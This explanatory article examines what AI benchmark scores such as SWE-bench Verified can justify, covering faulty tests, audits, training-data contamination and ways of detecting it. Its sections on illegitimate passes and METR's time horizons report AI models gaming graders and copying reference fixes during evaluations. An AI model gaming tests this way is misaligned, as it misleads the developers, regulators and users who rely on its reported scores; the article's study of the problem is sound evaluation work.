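# When benchmark results justify claims about what AI models can do

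## How a test score becomes a public claim

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a table of test scores. Most of these models are large language models, programs that have learned from vast quantities of text and code and can answer questions, write software or operate a computer. Each row of the table comes from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Readers usually draw broader conclusions from the scores, such as that a model could do part of a programmer's job or that it is too weak to be dangerous. These conclusions also depend on assumptions that people who quote the scores rarely state.

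There are good reasons to have benchmarks. Early AI research relied largely on promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. The field's main funder, the American defence research agency DARPA, had no good way of telling whether such projects were making progress. In the late 1980s, it began to set every team the same narrow problem, publish the data, and score the results on examples the teams had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarks back to that decision. A benchmark is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it makes models that take the same test comparable. On the testing company Vals AI's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified*, a programming test, the top model cost $1.29 and took under ten minutes per task, or about $645 for all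 500 tasks. Engineers would charge more than that to review 500 pieces of code. Developers can therefore run benchmarks regularly during development, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### One task, from bug report to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the records of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss its faults. A user who finds a fault files an issue, which is often a bug report. Somebody then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, sometimes with new tests that check the repair. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix, and discarded any case in which no test went from failing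 to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. In 2024, professional developers screened 1,699 of them for OpenAI, and 500 of those that passed became SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. The complaint is that Django's username check accepts a name that ends in a line break. This happens because Django compares each name with a pattern that ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break. The human fix, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the true end. The fix changes two lines because Django has one check for basic Latin letters and another for all alphabets.

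A model attempting this task gets the bug report and all of Django's code from before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. Software called the *harness* gives the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model writes (such as opening a file or searching for a word), and returns the results. At the end, the harness collects the model's proposed change, or patch.

The *grader* then decides whether an answer passes. For a business document, the grader may be a person or another model. Here it is a program that applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the code is properly repaired. For the username bug, such a test enters a name with a line break at the end and checks that Django rejects it. The pass-to-pass tests check that things that already worked still work, and the median task in the original benchmark has 51 of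 them. If any test in either set fails, the task counts as unsolved.

Plausible patches can fail. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, in which a model edited the right function but wrote the code as though a certain setting were always on. The patch failed a hidden test that ran the function with the setting off.

The score is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted, and a *leaderboard* ranks models by it. (Other leaderboards rank models by users' votes.) At the start of September 2026, Vals AI ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% (485 tasks), DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4% (482) and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.2% (481). The best model in the original 2023 paper had solved 1.96% of the larger set. OpenAI had already stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found unfair tests and leaked answers,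 and Vals AI has archived it.

### Five kinds of claim

A model passes 70% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and its launch post reports the figure. Based on that same figure, a reviewer writes that the model is better than its rival, someone in a meeting says it is good at coding, and the head of the software team wonders whether it can take over the bug reports.

"It passed 70% of these 500 tasks" is a **score claim**, a statement about what happened on a particular run. It assumes that the grader's verdicts were right and that the company described the run accurately. The score also depends on which tasks were run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI itself uses 484, because some tasks do not run reliably on its machines. It expects its own omissions to make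 a negligible difference, and it is probably right. But if a model solves 350 of the 500 tasks, leaving out 23 that it would have failed raises its score from 70.0% to 73.4%.

"It is better than its rival" is a **comparison claim**. It assumes that both models were tested under equal conditions and that the gap between them would persist on a fresh set of similar tasks. That gap can be as small as three tasks, as it is between first and second place on Vals AI's list. Equal conditions are also hard to arrange. The full Verified leaderboard on the SWE-bench site mixes models run in a simple loop with elaborate systems that make several attempts and review the results, so its maintainers also run every model in SWE-bench's own minimal harness and rank those results separately. This makes the comparison between models fair, but as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted, giving every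 model the same prompt doesn't measure the quality of the different harnesses, and a customer usually buys the model and the harness together.

"It is good at coding" is an **ability claim** because it goes beyond the tasks to the ability they are supposed to represent. It assumes that these 500 tasks fairly represent coding. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that about 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, nearly half come from Django, and about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, as estimated by the developers who screened them. They conclude that a score near the ceiling would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects. This is a real ability that models barely had in 2023, but coding also includes designing new systems and working out what a vague request means.

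"It can take over our bug reports" is a claim about **performance in use**, and it needs assumptions about one particular workplace. The company's code is probably private and therefore absent from the model's training data, which surely included Django. Its bug reports may be worse written than the ones that passed the benchmark's screening. Somebody also has to review each patch and put it into service. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) observes that SWE-bench leaves out these steps. Whether the model should take over the work also depends on how much effort it takes to find its failures. A 70% success rate is excellent if failures are easy to spot, but close to useless if an engineer must spend as long studying every patch as it would take to write one. A team may also get better results than the benchmark did if it has a better harness and a colleague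 on hand to clarify the task.

The remaining kind of claim, an **absence claim**, says that a model lacks some dangerous ability because it did badly on tests of that ability. An example is the claim that a model cannot break into a computer network unaided. Such claims require the extra assumption that the testers got the model's best performance, and that nobody with better tools or more computing time could get more from it. If a clumsy harness or an unfair test lowers the score, an absence claim is more likely to be false, whereas a claim that the model has the ability errs on the side of caution.

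### Valid for what?

Psychologists and educational testers worked on this problem for decades before language models existed. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), by the psychologist Samuel Messick, holds that validity belongs to the meaning people give to test scores and to what they do based on them: "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such". For example, a reading test may be a sound basis for choosing a child's next book but a poor one for judging her teacher. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a benchmark is valid without saying how its scores will be interpreted and used.

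Messick named two main reasons a test score may not mean what it is taken to mean. The test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the *construct*, the ability or property its makers want to measure. Or the scores may depend on something outside the construct, which can lower or raise them. For example, a maths paper in difficult English makes poor readers look worse at maths than they are, and a sight-reading exam makes a musician who already knows the piece look better at sight-reading.

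Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this view into a procedure. Whoever interprets a score should write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision, including its assumptions, and then make a second argument that weighs the evidence for those assumptions. Writing out the reasoning shows which evidence is worth collecting. Without it, testers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get, whether or not it supports their conclusion.

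Kane's later version of the chain has four links, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises. Scoring leads from an observed performance to a score, generalisation from that score to similar tasks, and extrapolation from similar tasks to the real domain. The last link is the decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the scheme to benchmarks and put it in a line of logic:

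M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. For generalisation alone, three assumptions are enough: the model is independent of the test data, the tasks are a random sample from a single population, and there are enough tasks. More ambitious inferences require adding assumptions to A. One bad assumption can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound, so it makes sense to check the weakest first.

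ImageNet is the image-recognition benchmark that established the reputation of modern neural networks. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The same ImageNet scores were therefore doubtful evidence of how often a model would mislabel pictures elsewhere, but rather good evidence of which model was better. A comparison between models can be more reliable than the raw scores behind it, and narrowing an overstretched claim is often enough to fix it.

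Some theorists hold that validity is a property of the test, and that a test is valid when the construct causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this account of what validity is compatible with the other view, which they treat as an account of how people come to know about validity. Someone reading a model's launch post needs the second account.

### Who relies on headline results

A *headline result* is the single score or rank that a launch post, news report or sales document puts forward. For about two years, many headline results came from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI calls a standard metric in the releases of leading models. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) traces how one such result was reported. The Chinese developer Qwen published scores for its model Qwen3-Coder on eight coding-related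 tasks, five of which resembled SWE-bench, and summarized them as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks" (agentic tasks are those in which a model acts by itself over many steps). An outside blog then compared the model's 67% on SWE-bench with 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and told its readers that Chinese models were winning. Shibaev and colleagues call the difference between such measurements and such claims a "meaning gap" and warn that it may influence which models companies deploy.

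Writers can report what a ranking leaves out. When Willison wrote about SWE-bench rankings in which OpenAI's highest entry ranked sixth, he added that the company's best coding model was not on the list.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, produced a comparable headline for buyers outside software. In 2025 OpenAI reported that 47.6% of the outputs of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, were as good as or better than the work of industry experts. Hua and colleagues cite the figure as part of a growing narrative about what AI can do at work, and doubt that such benchmarks are yet designed and reported well enough to support that narrative. Investors have much the same reason to look at scores as DARPA had, since they must choose among technical projects that they cannot easily judge themselves. Developers are willing to pay for high scores. Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that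 OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

Regulators also rely on benchmarks, so a score can affect a company's legal duties. Eriksson and colleagues explain that, under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk and are meant to help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure.

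Laboratories also write benchmarks into their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how much danger they pose, and in 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously. A low score there is used to support an absence claim, that the model lacks a dangerous ability. But OpenAI found that the original benchmark understated what models could do. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the 500 that passed screening, though some of the gain may have come from an easier mix of tasks. An understated score in a launch post loses the developer some sales, but under a safety rule it could exempt a model from stricter safeguards it should have met.

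## Whether a pass means the task was done

OpenAI had developers screen SWE-bench in 2024 partly because some of its tests failed correct fixes. Tests can also pass work that is wrong or unfinished. In either case, "it passed 70% of these 500 tasks" is still a true report of the test results, but the model may have completed more or less than 70% of the tasks.

Tests fail correct work mainly because a programmer wrote them to check one particular fix, and a model that has never seen that fix may solve the problem another way. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified task about a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The programmers who made the change wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the bug report. A model that gives its function another name fails before any test runs. In another task, the human fix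 dealt with three reported faults, but the description covers only one of them. Models often repaired that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Tests pass bad work when they check too little. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmers changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a cache, a store of recent results. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

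A little algebra shows how the two errors move a score. Suppose a model really does a share *p* of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share *r* of correct solutions and accepts a share *w* of wrong ones. The score is then

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions (*r*) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (*w*). A weak model that does 20% of the tasks correctly then scores 26%, six points too high, and a strong one that does 90% scores 82%, eight points too low. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56. As models improve, there are fewer wrong solutions to accept and more correct ones to reject, and no model can score above 1 − *r* without exploiting the grader. Real grading errors cluster on particular tasks and affect some models more than others, but as a rule of thumb, tests that reject correct solutions matter most near the top of a leaderboard.

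The cleanest way to measure how much bad tests distort scores is to keep the models' answers and change only the tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark covering 13 less-tested programming languages and their tools, did this for 63 tasks. With repaired tests, the pass rate of the same Claude Opus 5.5 patches rose by 38.1 percentage points. A much smaller Qwen model's pass rate rose by about 16 points, from 15.2% to 31.0%, so the bad tests had also hidden much of the difference between the two models. All 63 tasks had tests that needed repair, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

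### Two audits at OpenAI

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable solver. In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In another 26, they checked for things the task description left out, and the remaining seven had other faults.

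Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. They too had started from failures, in their case the 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, a rate of 35%. That rate would make about 30 of the 85 tasks invalid, or 6% of the benchmark's 500. They reached 10% by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved.

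Much of the gap between 59.4% and 10% disappears when both figures refer to the same set of tasks. A sample of tasks that good models fail will contain many unfair ones, because unfairness can itself cause failure. The 82 faulty tasks OpenAI found are 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The remaining disagreement may be partly about standards. Brand and Denain note that a reviewer who expects solvers to infer more from a project's conventions would find fewer invalid tasks. Sampling only failed tasks is also likely to miss those with lax tests, because models tend to pass them.

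A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The leading model was 19 points below a perfect score, but it could gain fewer than three of those points by doing better on sound tasks.

GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by memorized details of the projects' later history. By September, Claude Opus 5 had passed 485 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test. Only 418 tasks were outside the group OpenAI found faulty, so at least 67 of those passes were on faulty tasks. A good programmer could guess some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but guessing is unlikely to explain all 67. The last 13 points of the 97.0% score are therefore weak evidence of skill at fixing bugs.

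In February, OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports a second audit, which started from all 731 public tasks. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

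This audit could also catch lax tests, which inflate scores. The engineers picked them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, which is a large disagreement.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks, so even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed about 75 broken ones, which account for about ten points of its score. The figure is about eight points using the agents' count of broken tasks and about 14 using the engineers' count, and any sound task that the model failed adds to it. Some of these passes may be deserved, because a model can do the task properly and also happen to pick the function name that the tests require, but the number of such passes can't be worked out from the score.

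### Repairing the tests

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI reviewed all 731 tasks and released a corrected set in October 2026. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours, partly because they accepted a reworded task only after a second engineer, who had not seen the original, had solved it from the new text alone. They classified 403 of these 480 changes as dealing with faults that make correct work fail, and 56 as dealing with faults that make a task too easy or let unfinished work pass. The 480 changes do not amount to 480 wrong grades. In 223 cases they changed only the grading files, for instance to stop the grader from running thousands of irrelevant tests.

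A small ambiguity in the instructions can make a capable system fail a task. One task was to list the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expected "Sample" where a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". No system had solved it, but after the engineers added that the ending should be removed, all five systems they tried did. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 passed all but four of the 642 tasks in the corrected set (99.4%). Most of its earlier failures therefore did not show the limit of what it could do, although the fixes were public before the model existed and it may have seen some of them in training.

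The number of tasks that count as flawed also depends on what the auditor checks for. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding models, and checked whether each task's tests would reject at least one valid fix. AI models looked for demands in the tests that went beyond the task description. For each suspect demand, a model wrote a patch that followed the description but ignored that demand, then ran the tests on it. The audit found that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%, had tests that rejected a valid solution, although the two families of models used disagreed about 128 of these. A patch that people can run is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion. But a test that would reject one unusual fix may accept nearly everything that models write in practice, so a 48% rate of flawed tasks doesn't mean that 48% of correct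 answers fail.

Such faults are often found late, because weak models fail before they reach them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench Hard, where a model has to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Once the best systems were scoring near the maximum, they read the records of individual runs to check whether the passed tasks had been done and the failed ones had not. Of the 45 tasks, they found 15 with errors and 20 that a system could pass by a shortcut. After the repairs, the top system scored 100%, so in this case the high scores had not depended on the faults.

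### Illegitimate passes

A shortcut of this kind produces an *illegitimate pass*, a task that counts as solved although the model did not do it as intended. Researchers often call this cheating or "reward hacking". Whether the model broke an explicit rule or could have known better matters to anyone who wants to trust it with real work, but the pass is illegitimate either way. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating by its effect on the measurement, as the model's use of a gap between what the test should measure and how its makers built it. They divide it into *solution contamination*, in which the model gets information that gives the answer away, and *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the scoring program without solving the problem.

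In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models and where Hamin and Edelman work, used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests, and people confirmed every successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of runs had succeeded through solution contamination and 0.2% through grader gaming. The figure was 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit a known security flaw. These figures are lower limits because the tool may have missed cases. CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones.

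Grader gaming with an average effect this small can still distort a comparison between models. All the gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from one model, o4-mini, on five of 498 tasks. This adds about one percentage point to o4-mini's score and nothing to the scores of the four other models in the review. NIST's *Background* to the log review notes that loopholes effectively penalise the models that follow their instructions most closely.

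More recent models have produced far higher rates. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges examine 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only where the record showed a deliberate exploit that bore on the grade. Among SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared models had passed, the share with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding company Cursor, Jain reports 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark.

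The newest models may behave better, but these results don't establish this. Luo and colleagues used existing runs, and some test environments may have given models access to more than others did. The samples are also small, with 49 tasks for Fable 5 and 36 for Fable 5.1. And a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from the calculation, though Luo and colleagues found that this explained only about seven points of the fall between the two Fable models.

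Such high rates also help explain how a model can score above the percentage of tasks that are sound. The original human fix passes even the unfair tests, because the people who wrote it also wrote the tests to go with it. A model that obtains the fix therefore passes broken tasks as easily as sound ones.

Correcting a score for shortcuts is hard because a model that took one might have solved the task anyway. While preparing their new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they cut off its access to the source, it still solved 237 of them. A corrected score should therefore count those 237 and exclude only the other 114.

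### One model, three time horizons

The same choice made it impossible to put a number on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports a *time horizon* where most benchmarks report a percentage. The idea is to express difficulty in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of its tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

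P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% is also an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and somebody who already knew the project would be quicker.

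In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from two to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The curve is based on little data for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR introduced in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

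METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
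| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done otherwise. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it could not have done those tasks without the shortcut, and counting them as successes treats the shortcut as equal to doing the work. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining runs are typical. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the top of the curve, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

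METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depended too heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it treated them, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. The figure of 270 hours was also far beyond what its tasks could measure. The figures could not even be used to rank the model against others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

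METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable when a test breaks down, but it makes the conclusion less independent of the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

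METR updated its time horizon measure in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that no program can grade. One open-ended task required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the results themselves and found none of them useful.

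## Test questions in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and their source material. Even a perfect grader would pass both a model that worked out a bug fix and one that had memorized it, so a contaminated score is weaker evidence of how the model would do on tasks outside its training data.

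### How the answers get in

In the simplest case, the training data contains verbatim copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The questions were there even though Olmo 3's developers had filtered the data and were reporting scores on that benchmark. The developers have since fixed the error.

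Paraphrased test questions are harder to remove, because developers' filters mostly look for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, whatever the wording. They found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set (competition programming) and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. None of the filtering methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Some of these duplicates are hard to call leaks. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code contains functions that do so, including the code human programmers learn from.

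The material behind a test may also have been public before the test existed. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the task included a reference to such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, and Django did add the parameter in version 4.1.

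Training on data that only resembles the test can raise scores too. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half not used in training. On a separate benchmark of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%, but guessing would give 24%, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. By contrast, training on reworked MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. When the team mixed in duplicates of MuSR questions at the rate they had estimated for real training data, three small models still gained 10 to 11 points on unseen questions.

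Finally, a model can look up the answer during the test. Some did this on SWE-Bench Pro by copying fixes from the project's history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index for this reason in June 2026. After the firm replaced it with a different test, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

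*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that earlier access to something counts as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by a route other than the ability claimed. Whether a score is inflated therefore depends on the claim. A memorized patch is no use to a customer, because the project has already fixed that bug, so it inflates the score for almost any claim about skill. Knowing Django's release notes is part of knowing Django, so it is a fair advantage if the claim is about fixing Django. It is not if the claim is about fixing a company's private code, where the notes don't help. A good score after practice on similar puzzles supports the claim that a model can do that kind of puzzle, but not that it reasons well in general.

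Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may aim to cover every common task in training, and that users may not care how far a model can go beyond those tasks. This is a sensible way to build a product, but a score from such a model would support claims only about the kinds of task its training covered.

### Looking for traces

Developers who can search the training data usually look for long runs of words that it shares with the test. Outsiders can rarely do this, so they compare what a model writes with the reference solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from a specification, uses this measure:

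C = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

G₁₂ is the collection of all runs of 12 consecutive tokens (roughly, words and symbols) in the model's code, and R₁₂ is the same for the reference code. C is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the reference code. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and 75% on 13, and reached 98.4% on one. Claude Opus 5 exceeded 50% on 25 tasks, and eight other models did not exceed 50% on any task.

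Overlap on that scale is unlikely to be a coincidence in a whole program, but it could easily be one in a short fix, where there may be only one natural way to write the line. Low overlap does not show that the solution was absent from the training data, because the model may have learned the method and written it in different words. C also does not measure how many of the tasks the model would have failed without memorization.

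Likelihood tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and it tends to predict text from its training data unusually well. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems:

L = (1/c) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

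Here xᵢ is the i-th token of a problem and c is the number of characters in it. Dividing by c makes problems of different lengths comparable. Models with a higher L tended to have larger drops in score on newly written problems, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.36). The models with the highest and lowest L were two versions of the same Mixtral model, and their scores dropped by about the same amount. Predictable text also gets a high L, even if the model has never seen it.

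The method has become less useful. Most commercial models do not provide the probabilities it needs. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which the signal was weak for modern models, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that later training on human feedback can erase the signal.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) credits Oren and colleagues with a question-order test, which gives firmer evidence but only about whether the benchmark file itself was in the training data. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then to, say, 999 random shufflings of it. If the order of the questions is arbitrary and the model never saw the file, the published order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most probable. A published order that scores clearly higher than the shuffled ones is therefore strong evidence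 that the file was in the training data. The test misses questions that entered the training data one at a time or in paraphrase, and like the likelihood test, it requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Asking models to recite the answers

Testers without access to a model's probabilities can prompt it for details of the test questions. OpenAI automated this for its February 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, human fix and tests, then had 15 turns to draw out details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. It could vary its prompts or write the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

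All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django should not query its database when a username is missing, and it returned the exact condition added by the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, which OpenAI says received only the task's ID, reproduced both lines of the Django fix with the right line numbers.

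These examples prove that the models were exposed to benchmark material in training, but OpenAI gave no overall rate, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning may not need it to solve the task. Failure to recite a fix is weak evidence that a model never saw it, since a different prompt might have worked. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found rarer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix verbatim.

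In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each SWE-bench Verified bug report to a model piece by piece and note when the model supplied something the prompts had not contained. This happened on more than 65% of tasks for every model tested, and on more than 18% the model supplied details of the patch or the tests. The lower figure is safer evidence that tasks were in the training data, because a programmer who knows a project can often guess which file a bug is in. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on projects outside it.

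Developers now mention the problem when they launch models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, quotes a note beside the SWE-Bench Pro score in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 post, which says that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". A footnote in Anthropic's post for Claude Opus 4.7 says that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in three SWE-bench tests. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic then left the flagged problems out of its headline numbers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) says it did, while Ganhotra complains that the labs add footnotes to their scores but keep reporting them. Dropping the flagged problems changes the test, so a reader who compares two launch tables needs to know whether they were dropped.

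### Newly written twins

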